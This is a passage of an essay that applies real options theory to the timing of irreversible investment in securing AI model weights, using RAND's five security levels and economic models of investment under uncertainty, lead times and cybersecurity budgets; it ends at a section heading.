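# Real options theory and the timing of irreversible security investment at AI developers

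## The decision and the ideas needed to analyse it

Real options theory is the part of economics that deals with when to make an irreversible investment whose value is still uncertain. Companies that train the most advanced AI models face this kind of choice. Such a company may expect to someday have a model that a foreign state would go to great lengths to steal, but it doesn't know when. A facility that could keep that state out takes years to build, so the company has to decide today, on a poor forecast, whether to start one.

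If the company starts building its defences now and the dangerous model arrives late or never, it will have tied up money and staff in security that protects little of value. If it waits and the model arrives early, the model may spend a year or two behind defences that a state can get through.

### Model weights and the five security levels

A trained AI model consists of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the files containing them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why weights are such an attractive target. To produce a leading model without stealing one, a company needs computing power, data and algorithmic know-how. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only computers to run the model and its architecture (the layout of the network), which the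 thief may be able to infer from the weights. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

The same organisation sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and set a security level against each class. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report on protecting research know-how, reprint both scales, which in short run as follows:

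| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access |
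| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources behind them |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget rises a hundredfold from SL2 to SL3 and again from SL4 to SL5. The defences also change in kind. SL1 and SL2 mostly require thorough basic security practices, such as prompt software updates, strong passwords and keeping weights off laptops. At SL3 the developer has to guard against its own employees. At SL4 it can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points and has to enforce limits in specialised hardware. At SL5 the weights, except those in production use, are kept on a network with no outside connection. RAND's benchmarks are two independent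 layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

Developers do not publish their security level. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few working on parts of SL4. She co-leads a cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force and based the estimate, now more than a year old, on her dealings with the companies. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

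The experts whom RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they also disagreed about how much protection the higher levels would provide. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If either group is right, spending on SL5 looks like a poor investment at any date, and the timing question matters much less. Timing matters most on the intermediate view, which underlies the five-level scale, that strong protection against states is possible but very expensive.

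### The cost of building and the cost of operating

The money for protection at this level goes into buildings, hardware and people. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the same task force, calls for facilities modelled on the rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secrets, AI chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the machine around them, and staff who have passed deep background checks. A developer can hire a builder for the facilities, but it has to persuade a chip maker years ahead, while the chip's design can still be changed, and vet its staff one by one.

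Reliable figures for the cost of security are hard to find. In the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team guessed that full protection would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He added that he had no well-calibrated estimate, so the figure is best read as meaning that the cost would be large.

Once the protection is in place, it also makes the developer's work harder. Researchers on an isolated network cannot use outside tools, and many of them may lose access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens. At SL5 an engineer may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to debug a critical fault in production. Thiergart thought that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in secret government programmes, where each person sees only a small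 part of the work, would reduce productivity at AI companies by a prohibitive amount. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the constraints of protecting research know-how also grow with the security level. They become noticeable at the third level and are likely to reshape how the organisation works at the fourth and fifth.

People often run these two costs together, and for a decision about timing that is a mistake. The developer pays the building cost once and mostly cannot get it back. It pays the operating cost month by month, and only after what may be called activation, the moment when it starts to operate under a protection that it has already prepared. It could own a finished facility and go on working as before. So the complaint that SL5 would slow research to a crawl, even if entirely correct, is mainly a reason to activate late. It is a much weaker reason to build late. (Weaker,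 but not nothing: an idle facility still needs guards and upkeep, and the chips in it grow old.)

### How a good investment can be worth delaying

Businesses usually judge an investment by the net present value (NPV) rule, under which they invest whenever the expected benefits exceed the costs, after discounting both for time. Discounting means that money counts for less the later it arrives. At an interest rate of 10 percent, $110 next year is worth $100 today.

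*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) argues that this rule goes wrong when the investor cannot undo the investment and could make it later instead. A sunk cost is money that no later decision can recover. Pindyck's example is a steel plant, which is useful for little besides making steel, so its resale value falls when demand for steel falls. Less specialised purchases are partly sunk as well. Office computers resell for well below their purchase price even when new, and a company that lets people go does not recover what it spent on hiring and training them. The key quantity for a secure facility is its reusable share, the fraction of the investment that keeps its value if the expected threat does not arrive.

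In his two-period example, a firm can spend $800 to build a factory that makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent.

Suppose that the firm builds now. It sells one widget at once for $100, and in every later year it expects $100 on average. That stream is worth $1,100 today, so

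NPV of building now = −800 + 1,100 = $300.

The rule says build. But suppose that the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up. In that case it pays $800 for a factory that is then worth $1,650, a gain of $850. If the price has gone down, the factory would be worth only $550, and the firm keeps its money. Hence

NPV of waiting = (0.5 × 850) / 1.1 = $386.

Waiting is worth $86 more than building now, although building now was also a good investment. By waiting, the firm gives up the first year's sale of $100. It saves about $73 in interest because it pays the $800 a year later, if it pays at all. It also has a one-in-two chance of avoiding a purchase that would have lost $250, and that chance is worth about $114 today. Without the chance to back out, waiting would be worth less than building now.

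A firm in this position holds a real option, which is the right, without the obligation, to make, delay, expand or abandon a physical or organisational investment. Pindyck compared it to a call option on a share, which lets the holder buy at a fixed price or decline to buy if the share is worth less. The firm's opportunity to build is worth $386 while it stays open, and building uses it up. Building the factory now therefore costs 800 + 386 = $1,186, more than the $1,100 the factory is worth. Waiting is worth $86 more than building now. This difference is the option value of waiting, which is what a decision-maker gains by keeping an irreversible choice open until they know more.

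Delay is not always wise. If the factory cost less than about $642, the firm should build at once, because the sale lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of being able to back out. If the firm had to build now or never, there would be no option to preserve and the NPV rule would be correct. Jinhua Zhao's lecture slides list four conditions under which waiting has value: the payoff is uncertain, the investor will learn something by delaying, the investor is able to delay, and the investment is costly to reverse.

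### Lead time and the three positions

An AI developer clearly meets the condition of uncertainty, but whether it meets the other three conditions is debatable. The ability to delay is the hardest to apply, because Pindyck assumed that the firm could build its factory instantly, so a firm in his example that waits a year can act on the news the day it arrives.

A developer that waits to invest in a protection may learn too late that it needed the protection sooner. The lead time, which economists also call time-to-build or an investment lag, is the time between the decision to invest and the day the protection works. RAND warned that some of the SL5 measures could take years. Suppose that a facility takes three years to build and the developer expects to need it in five. The developer then has two years of slack, the time it can wait and still have the facility ready. If it spends both years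 watching the field and then learns that the dangerous model is only one year away, it faces an exposure gap of two years even if it starts building that day. During that gap, it has the model but not the facility to protect it.

Advice on preparing for advanced AI can run into this problem without resolving it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that security measures respond to demonstrations of capability, but also warns that, on the shortest credible forecasts, many preparations may not mature in time. Both points are sensible. Whether a developer can follow the recommendation and still be ready in time depends on how much notice a demonstration gives and how long the measures take.

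A secure facility also differs from the factory in that it prevents a loss instead of earning revenue. Its benefit is the harm a theft would cause multiplied by how much the facility reduces the chance of theft, and neither has a market price.

The developer has three choices. It can wait and commit to the facility only once forecasts have improved. It can build now, reasoning that any clear warning will come too late for a project with such a long lead time. Or it can prepare in stages, paying first for the steps that shorten the remaining lead time and deciding on the rest later.

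### Where the theory comes from

Real options theory grew out of the pricing of financial options and the study of factories, mines and other industrial projects. It has been applied to computer security for some time. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reviews work in which Gordon and colleagues treated cybersecurity spending as a real option whose payoff is the losses it avoids. They found that when firms share information about threats, their uncertainty falls, waiting becomes less valuable, and they invest sooner.

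Two lines of recent formal work on AI come close to the developer's problem. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026), who works at an investment firm, modelled a company that can adopt AI fully, run a small pilot, or wait to see how the technology improves. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the capability it builds exceeds the pilot's cost. Running a pilot is similar to preparing in stages. But the model covers customers of AI rather than its developers, omits competition, and assumes that a deployment starts earning as soon as the company pays for it, so there is no lead time.

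Other security models can help a developer decide how much to spend, but not when to commit the money. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), the amount depends on the size of the loss from a breach multiplied by the capability of the AI system. When this product is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing on defence specific to AI. Above that, it should spend one less than the square root of the product for each unit of AI it deploys, so a product of 9 calls for two units of defence per unit of AI. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who spends money on finding and repairing flaws. In one of its numerical cases, attack remains profitable even when the defender does the best it can, and the chance of a compromise is one in three.

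Writers on AI security make only informal arguments about timing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that expect to need the higher security levels to start the slow items early, because doing so "preserves optionality even if precise timelines remain uncertain". Thiergart and colleagues describe their aim in much the same terms. The term "optionality" comes from option theory, but neither group calculates what the option is worth or how much a developer should be willing to pay to keep it.

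## The case for waiting until forecasts improve

In Pindyck's factory example, the price of widgets changes once and then stays fixed. A developer's estimate of what a secure facility is worth will keep changing for years, and the forecast will never be final. The developer therefore needs a rule for how high the estimate must be before it commits. McDonald and Siegel (1986) derived one in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*. Their simulations showed that, for reasonable values of the inputs, an investor should wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

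### How far benefits must exceed costs

McDonald and Siegel let both the benefits and the cost vary over time. Pindyck works through the simpler case in which the cost stays fixed. A firm can pay a sunk cost I, whenever it likes, for a project worth V. The value V wanders according to

dV = αV dt + σV dz.

Here dV is the change in V over a short time dt. The drift α is V's average growth rate. The term dz is a random shock that averages zero, and the volatility σ sets the size of its effect. With σ at 20 percent, V typically ends a year about 20 percent above or below where drift alone would have taken it. V follows a geometric Brownian motion, so it can rise or fall at any moment but never jumps. The firm can always see V's current value.

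The interest rate is r. The payout rate δ is the yearly income from a finished project, as a share of V. The firm gives up this income while it waits. For an apartment building, this income is the rent.

Let F(V) be the value of the option to invest. The option pays no income while the firm holds it, so its whole return has to come from growth in its value. Pindyck shows that this return is at the right level only if

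½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0,

where F′ is the slope of F and F″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Functions of the form F = AV^b, with A a constant, solve this equation when b satisfies the quadratic

½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0.

The quadratic has one negative root and one positive root greater than 1. If b were negative, the option's value would grow without limit as the project's value fell toward zero, so b must be the positive root.

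What remains is to find the investment threshold V*, the level the expected benefit must reach before investing beats waiting. At V* the option must be worth exactly what the firm gets by using it, so A(V*)^b = V* − I. The two sides must also have the same slope at that point, so bA(V*)^(b−1) = 1. If the slopes differed, the firm could do better by investing a little earlier or a little later. Multiplying the slope condition by V* and substituting gives b(V* − I) = V*, and therefore

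V* = [b/(b − 1)] I.

Suppose that the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4 percent. The middle term of the quadratic vanishes and leaves b(b − 1) = 2r/σ². At a volatility of 20 percent the right-hand side is 0.08/0.04 = 2, so b = 2 and V* = 2I. At 40 percent it is 0.08/0.16 = 0.5, so b is about 1.37 and V* is about 3.7I. The formula gives these multiples of the cost for other values, with the interest rate still at 4 percent:

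| Volatility | Threshold at a 4% payout rate | Threshold at an 8% payout rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 × cost | 1.1 × cost |
| 20% | 2.0 × cost | 1.4 × cost |
| 30% | 2.8 × cost | 1.8 × cost |
| 40% | 3.7 × cost | 2.3 × cost |

Higher volatility raises the threshold because a firm that waits can still profit if V rises and can decline to invest if it falls. A higher payout rate lowers the threshold because the firm forgoes more income each year it waits.

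Suppose a facility costs $100 million and would prevent $150 million of expected harm. Building it now is worth a net $50 million. With 20 percent volatility and a 4 percent payout, the option to build it is worth $56 million, so the developer should wait even though the benefits exceed the costs by half.

Pindyck thought this reasoning explained an odd episode in the oil industry. In the mid-1980s, oil prices fell and became harder to predict. Oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases, which gave them the right to drill, but cut spending on developing the fields.

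Nobody knows the right volatility for security at an AI developer, but it is unlikely to be low. Pindyck regarded 20 to 30 percent as conservative for many ordinary projects. If a developer's estimate of what a facility is worth could easily double or halve within a year, its volatility is around 70 percent, and with both rates at 4 percent the threshold is about eight times the cost. On those assumptions, a developer could believe a facility was worth five times its cost and still be right to wait.

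The formula fits a secure facility worst in assuming that the payout rate stays constant forever. The facility's payout is the harm it prevents each year, which is close to zero while the developer has no model that a state would bother to target, but would jump on the day a dangerous model arrived. Pindyck notes that at a payout rate of zero a firm would never invest, however valuable the project. That is sensible advice if the developer can switch on the defence the day it needs it.

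The developer also can't take its numbers from a market. Pindyck's method of pricing the option requires a traded asset whose price moves in step with V. He expects such an asset to exist for most commodities, but none exists for the value of keeping model weights secret. A developer can still use the formula if it chooses its own discount rate, but Pindyck concedes that no theory then identifies the correct one. The table is therefore a good guide to what raises or lowers the threshold, but not to the threshold's value for a real facility.

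### Why only bad news makes waiting worthwhile

Some years earlier, Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had boiled the decision down to one comparison. (Ben Bernanke later chaired the US Federal Reserve. At the time he wanted to explain why investment swings so sharply over the business cycle.) In his model an investor decides each period whether to commit to a project. New information will arrive next period, and by then the project will cost more, either because the investor has lost output in the meantime or because building in a hurry is expensive. The investor should commit now only if

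cost of delay > chance that next period's news reveals a mistake × size of the mistake.

The size of the mistake is what the investor would then pay to get the lost option back.

The right-hand side contains nothing about good outcomes. Bernanke (1983) called this the bad news principle, meaning that, given what a project returns today, the willingness to invest in it depends only on how bad the possible bad news is. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains why the good news drops out. A firm that enters a market now and one that waits for good news before entering earn the same profits once the good news has arrived. They differ only in that the first collects some profits before then, perhaps poor ones, and the second pays the entry cost later, or never.

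Pindyck's factory illustrates this. With a good price of $150 and a bad price of $50, waiting beat building now by $86. If the good price were $300, building now would be worth $750 more, but so would waiting, and the gap would still be $86. If the good price stayed at $150 and the bad price were $25, building now would be worth $125 less. Waiting would be worth the same as before, because a firm that waits doesn't build when the price falls, so its advantage would grow to $211. If the bad price were $70, the firm should build at once.

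Bernanke dismissed net present value as a guide to irreversible commitments. He pointed out that it is easy to construct examples in which an investor should immediately start a project with a tiny positive value but delay one with an enormous value.

For security spending, news is "good" if it means the facility will be needed, such as news that a hostile state is about to try to steal the developer's models. News is "bad" if it means the threat will come late or not at all, perhaps because the models turn out less dangerous than expected or a cheaper defence is enough. If the principle applies, a developer deciding when to build should consider how likely it is to end up with a facility it doesn't need, and how much of the money it could get back, rather than how bad a theft could be in the worst case.

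That is an awkward conclusion for anyone who argues for early building from the size of the possible catastrophe. However, it depends on protection that works at once. The good news drops out only because an investor who has waited can act on it immediately and do as well from then on as one who invested early. In Maoz's model, as in Pindyck's, a firm earns profits from the moment it invests. A developer that waits may instead face an exposure gap. In Bernanke's comparison the harm it risks during that gap belongs on the left, as a cost of delay, and it can be as large as the harm from a theft. So once the lead time is long, the severity of the worst case matters again. (A lead time doesn't automatically favour an early start, though. Majd and Pindyck (1987), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, found that in projects that take time to build, uncertainty can discourage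 investment even more.)

Delay can make sense even for an investor who is sure that some investment is needed. Bernanke imagined an energy-importing country whose suppliers have just formed a cartel that may not last. Investors can buy equipment that saves energy or uses a lot of it. Either kind seems better than idle funds in every period, yet investment can collapse while investors wait to learn how long the cartel will last. A developer may be in a similar position if it is certain it will need strong protection but doesn't know whether it will train models at one giant site or a dozen smaller ones.

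Waiting also makes sense only if news is expected, since Bernanke observed that uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon does not affect the decision. Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, studied a firm that knows the tax rate will change on a certain date but not what the new rate will be. The firm's best plan always includes a period of delay, and once the new rate is known, it quickly carries out the projects it postponed. The delay is short if there is little uncertainty. If the change is far off, the firm keeps investing and stops only as the date approaches. The result also held when the date was random, which is closer to a developer's situation, as long as the expected wait was not too long.

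A firm can delay investing more safely when nobody else is likely to take its projects in the meantime. An AI developer has only part of this advantage. No rival will build its facility for it, but several developers may need the same specialist builders, chips and vetted engineers. If the same news prompts them all to invest, they will need these at the same time.

### Security budgets that wait for the first breach

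Economists who study computer security started from the question of how much to spend. Much of their work extends a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, published in 2002. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, restate it as follows. An attack occurs with probability p. It gets through the existing defences with probability v and then causes a loss ℓ, so the expected loss is vpℓ. If the company spends an extra amount z on security, the chance that an attack gets through falls from v to S(z, v). The company should choose z to maximise

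[v − S(z, v)]pℓ − z,

which is the reduction in expected loss minus the spending. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each further dollar reduces S by less than the one before. For the two families of functions they considered, the best z is always below 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss.

Callegaro and colleagues illustrate their own version with a company that faces about 60 attacks a year. Of these, 65 percent would succeed, at an average cost of $10,000 each, so the expected loss is $390,000 a year. In their example, S equals v divided by (1 + 0.1z), with z in thousands of dollars. Under the original formula, the company should spend about $52,000, which would cut the success rate from 65 percent to about 10 percent and the expected loss to about $62,000. This spending is well below the 37 percent ceiling of $143,000.

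The model assumes diminishing returns, which is reasonable for ordinary security, where the first dollars go to software updates and strong passwords, but doubtful for SL5. A network that is only mostly isolated may protect very little, because the attackers SL5 is meant to stop have the resources to look for the remaining gaps. The model also covers only one period, so a company can't use it to decide when to invest.

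Gordon and Loeb addressed timing themselves a year later in *Information Security Expenditures and Real Options*, written with William Lucyshyn. *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags, 2018) summarises their argument. A company can't be certain which defences it will need until somebody attacks it. So it can be rational to spend part of the security budget at the start and hold the rest until a breach shows where the money should go, as long as the breach isn't catastrophic. If companies behave this way, their security spending should depend heavily on the breaches they suffer.

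A small example with invented figures shows when the policy pays. Suppose that a company has already paid for the basics and is considering a further defence that costs $4 million. If a certain kind of attack turns out to be common, the defence will prevent $9 million in losses. If the attack turns out to be rare, the defence will prevent nothing. The two cases are equally likely. Ignoring interest, the value of buying now is

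0.5 × 9 − 4 = $0.5 million.

Now let the company wait a year. If the attack is common, the company suffers $1 million of the $9 million in losses, buys the defence and prevents the remaining $8 million. If the attack is rare, it keeps its money. The value of waiting is

0.5 × (8 − 4) = $2 million,

which is four times as much.

This result depends on the assumption that the first year's breaches would cost $1 million. If they would cost $4 million, waiting and buying at once are equally good, and above that figure the company should buy at once. Bernanke's comparison gives the same threshold, since the expected cost of delay is half of the first year's losses and the expected cost of a mistaken purchase is half of $4 million. For most companies the first breach is a small part of the losses they could prevent, but with model weights it may be nearly all of them, because the developer cannot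 take the copy back and a defence bought afterwards protects only its later models.

For *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) interviewed executives, surveyed a larger group of them, and studied four companies that had suffered well-known breaches (Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase). They found that companies raise security spending immediately and significantly after a major breach, which they considered consistent with the wait-and-see approach. In the survey, companies that had recently suffered a major breach also differed from the others in the share of their IT budget they spent on security. A major breach often hurts earnings badly in the year it happens, but the long-term effects, such as on the share price, are usually insignificant.

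These findings are better evidence that companies wait and see than that they are right to do so. A company might spend more after a breach because it had deliberately held back part of its budget, or because it had neglected security and the breach frightened it. The survey makes the first explanation less plausible, since firms of all kinds had trouble estimating what future breaches would cost them, and a firm can't calculate the value of the option to wait without such an estimate. The finding about share prices matters most to the argument because it explains why a retailer or a bank can tolerate a first breach. It gives an AI developer little reason to do the same, because a stolen model could go on doing damage for years, much of it to other people.

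### Learning where attackers will strike

A breach can also teach a company which of its many weak points attackers prefer. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models this process. A defender protects an asset against several possible threats and can stop each one by paying for the matching defence. Attackers target the weakest point, which the defender may not know in advance. The attack reveals it, the defender repairs it, the attackers move on to the next weakest point, and so on.

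Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system has ten weak points and that closing each one costs $1 million. Attackers will find only three worth the effort, but the defender can't tell which three. Closing all ten in advance costs $10 million. Waiting to close the three until they are attacked costs $3 million plus the damage from three breaches. If each breach costs $500,000, waiting costs $4.5 million in total and is far better. If each breach costs $3 million, waiting costs $12 million, and the defender should close all ten at the start.

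Böhme and Moore found that the best mix of early and late spending depends on how much the defender knows about future attacks and on the sunk costs of upgrading after an attack. They concluded that spending too little on security can be rational, even when effective defences are available and work regardless of what anyone else does. Their result on sunk costs matters for an AI developer because late repairs to a building or a chip may mean starting again, whereas late repairs to software are often cheap.

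Their two case studies were computers that criminals had taken over and payment-card security. In both fields attackers strike constantly, and the losses eventually appear on someone's statement. A state agency that spends years on a single operation has good reason to find a weak point and leave it alone until the model is worth taking, which gives the defender nothing to learn from until then.

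Herath and Herath (2008), in *Investments in Information Security*, focused on learning. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts with an estimate and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. A company buys a security system, checks afterwards how well it has performed (a "postaudit"), and uses the result to decide what to do next. Chronopoulos and colleagues report that the system was for detecting intruders, and that the method favours buying in stages. Herath and Herath applied the method to real data on e-mail and spam.

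How much a company learns by waiting depends on how often it makes new observations. Bernanke compared an investor's belief to an urn of black and white marbles, in which the share of white marbles is the estimated chance of a favourable outcome and each new observation adds one marble. If 5 of 10 marbles are white, a favourable outcome raises the estimate from 50 to about 55 percent, but if 500 of 1,000 are white, it barely changes the estimate. People who know little therefore have the most to gain from waiting, and AI developers seem to be in that position.

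Waiting improves a forecast only if new evidence keeps arriving. A company that filters e-mail gets thousands of messages a day, but an AI developer may face one serious attempt by a state in several years and may never detect it. If nothing seems to happen for two years, the threat may be absent, the existing defences may be working, or somebody may already have the weights. A developer can't revise its estimate sensibly until it can tell these cases apart, and to do that it has to buy good enough monitoring in advance.

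A developer can also learn about its security without being attacked. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016), an extension of *The Iterated Weakest Link*, models spending on secure engineering before a company releases its software. In that model, early spending reduces the defender's uncertainty about its weak points and raises attackers' costs. A developer that hires skilled people to break into its own systems learns some of what a breach would have taught it, without the losses. This undercuts the practice of waiting for breaches, but it does much less to weaken the argument for waiting for better forecasts, because a developer can't learn from testing when it will have a model that a state would want to steal.

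### Threats and defences that change during the wait

The original Gordon-Loeb model treats the threat as fixed. Tatsumi and Goto (2010), in *Optimal Timing of Information Security Investment*, let it rise or fall over time and asked when a company should invest as well as how much. When the threat tends to grow, the company should invest later and spend more. When it tends to shrink, the company should invest immediately and spend less. More efficient security technology brings the investment forward and reduces its cost. (In a 2016 paper, *Rational Theory of Information Security Battle*, the two added an attacker who earns a reward, in order to study preemptive behaviour.)

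Under the McDonald-Siegel formula, a growing threat can be a reason to wait longer. For a given total return, faster expected growth in V means a lower payout rate, which raises the threshold for investing. If most of the danger lies in the future, the company loses little by leaving its defences until later, and can then buy bigger ones. But a developer could safely wait only if it could absorb any breach in the meantime and if the bigger defences worked as soon as it paid for them. If attackers are getting better quickly and a facility takes years to build, a growing threat is a reason to start sooner.

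In the 2025 model by Callegaro and colleagues, each cyberattack makes further attacks more likely for a while. This reflects evidence that attacks come in clusters, for instance after somebody discovers a flaw in widely used software. With their standard figures, attacks begin at a rate of 27 a year, each attack adds 9 to the rate, and half of that increase is gone after about 17 days. The company can change its security spending continuously, and its security level loses value at 20 percent a year as technology goes out of date. It should spend whenever an extra dollar of security is worth more than a dollar to it, and spend faster the higher that value is. A company that reacts to attacks in this way does significantly better than one that fixes its spending in advance, and also better than one that assumes attacks arrive independently.

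This is good evidence for flexible budgets at companies that suffer frequent, modest attacks. The benefit comes from responding within days, which the company can do because every dollar it spends improves its security immediately. It has to notice the attacks, but it doesn't need to know which succeeded. Because the model uses only the average loss per breach, a company facing about 39 breaches a year at $10,000 each has the same expected loss as one with a 1 percent chance each year of a single $39 million breach. But the first company can learn from its attacks and adjust, while the second, whose problem is much closer to the developer's, will probably see nothing for decades and then take the whole loss at once.

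Defences can also change during the wait. Chronopoulos and colleagues criticised Gordon and Loeb's work on timing because it derived no optimal rule and did not account for the chance that better security products would come onto the market. Their own model includes that chance, but it covers when a company should suspend or abandon its operations rather than when to build a defence with a long lead time.

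In the basic version of the model, a company runs a project that earns a steady revenue, and the loss from a security breach follows a geometric Brownian motion. No new defence will ever become available, so the company can only carry on or close the project for good. In a hypothetical numerical example, the NPV rule would have it close when the loss reaches 27. But closing is irreversible and the loss may fall again, so the company should wait until the loss reaches 27 multiplied by b/(b − 1), where b depends on the interest rate and on the growth rate and volatility of the loss. With an interest rate of 10 percent and a growth rate of 1 percent, the threshold is 36 at a volatility of 10 percent and 45 at a volatility of 20 percent.

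In the extended model, a new security control arrives at random. In any short period dt, it becomes available with probability λdt, where λ is the average number of arrivals per year. The company can now suspend the project, wait for the control, install it and reopen. Because stopping is less drastic when the company can restart, it should stop at a lower level of loss than before. This flexibility is worth more when the control is more likely to arrive, especially if future losses are very uncertain.

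An AI developer could conclude from this that a temporary halt is easier to justify when better protection is on its way. The model is less useful for deciding when to pay for SL5. Its new control makes the project more productive and does not change the losses from breaches, whereas SL5 is meant to reduce the chance of theft and would probably make researchers less productive. The model also assumes that the company cannot influence the rate at which the control arrives. That is realistic for a software patch, which a supplier writes for thousands of customers. But very few customers need a chip that can protect a model from a hostile state, and if they all wait for one, a chip maker has little reason to design it.

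## The case for starting before the forecast is clear

The case for waiting is strongest for a firm that can build instantly. In *Investment Lags*, Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) found that when a factory takes long enough to build, greater uncertainty can lead a firm to invest sooner.

### Why good news starts to matter

One change to Pindyck's widget factory is enough to show the first half of their argument. As before, the factory costs $800, the interest rate is 10 percent, and today's price of $100 will move next year to either $150 or $50 and stay there. But now suppose that the firm pays at the start and the factory takes a year to build. A firm that starts now makes its first sale next year, so

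NPV of starting now = −800 + 1,000 = $200.

A firm that waits starts only if the price goes up, and makes its first sale the year after next, so

NPV of waiting = 0.5 × (1,500 − 800) / 1.1 = $318.

When the factory takes time to build, waiting is worth $118 more than starting now, compared with $86 more when it takes no time. So a lead time alone is not a reason to start early.

However, the good price now affects the decision, because with a one-year lead time a firm that waits gives up next year's sale, which is worth more the higher the good price is. When building was instant, a firm that waited gave up this year's sale, which was worth $100 whatever the news, so no good price was high enough to justify starting at once. With the lead time, starting now and waiting would both be worth $1,500 if the good price were $410, and above that price the firm should start at once.

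Bernanke's bad news principle therefore no longer holds when building takes time. For an AI developer, a high price in the good outcome corresponds to a severe threat, so the more harm the facility would prevent each year, the more harm a late start can allow.

The second half of the argument is that the firm can limit its losses by closing a finished factory if the price no longer covers the cost of running it. A very low price then does the firm no more harm than a fairly low one, while profits keep rising as the price rises. Unlike a firm that builds instantly, a firm with a lead time of six years doesn't know the price at which it will open, and the more volatile the price, the further it may have moved by then. Because the firm keeps the gains and can avoid most of the losses, a wider spread of possible prices makes it more attractive to have a factory under way.

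Uncertainty raises the value of waiting, as in the standard model. But when an investment has a long lead time, uncertainty also raises the value of starting, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

### The price at which a firm should start

The thresholds that Bar-Ilan and Strange published are unreliable. In *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, Sødal (2001) reported an error that affected all their numerical results and argued that some of their conclusions needed changing. Bar-Ilan and Strange already knew about the error when he contacted them, and had suggested a correction. Later researchers have solved the model again.

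Al-Foraih, Johnson and Duck give one such solution in *Investment Lags*, which has the same title as the original. In their example, a firm can build a plant that makes one unit a year at a running cost of 1. The plant takes six years to build, the price of its output has no trend, and the interest rate is 2.5 percent. The firm pays an entry cost of 1 when the plant is delivered and can close it later at no cost. It should start building when the price reaches 1.146 and close the plant if the price falls to 0.793. A firm that ignored its options would start building at 1.025, which covers the running cost and the interest on the entry cost.

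Solving these equations with a volatility of 10 percent reproduces both prices. The start prices for other levels of volatility are as follows:

| Volatility | Start price if building is instant | Start price if building takes six years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 1.14 |
| 30% | 1.56 | 1.12 |
| 40% | 1.72 | 1.09 |

When building is instant, more volatility always raises the price at which a firm should start. With a six-year lead time, this start price rises with volatility to about 15 percent above running cost and then falls. At a volatility of 40 percent, a firm that can build instantly should wait for a price 72 percent above its running cost, while a firm with the six-year lead time should start at 9 percent above. But every start price is at least 2.5 percent above running cost, so in these cases uncertainty weakens the argument for waiting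 without justifying a project that would otherwise lose money.

Maoz altered the model so that he could solve it exactly. In *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship* (2008), he found that uncertainty discourages investment as usual if the lead time is short enough, but that a long enough lead time produces an inverse U. The working-paper version, *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, shows that this curve is the profit level at which the firm invests, which first rises with uncertainty and then falls, as in the right-hand column above. The longer the lead time, the wider the range over which more uncertainty encourages investment.

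However, the example from Al-Foraih and colleagues is unusually favourable to an early start because the entry cost equals just one year of running costs, so the firm can avoid nearly all its spending on the plant by closing it. If the plant cost nothing to run, closing it would save nothing, and more uncertainty would raise the start price however long the lead time.

How well the result carries over to a secure facility therefore depends on how the cost of building compares with the cost of operating. The developer can avoid operating costs by putting off activation, so it has more reason to build early if they make up most of the total. The argument is much weaker if buildings and hardware account for most of the cost, because the developer will have spent that money before it learns whether it needed them.

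### When a shortage costs more than idle capacity

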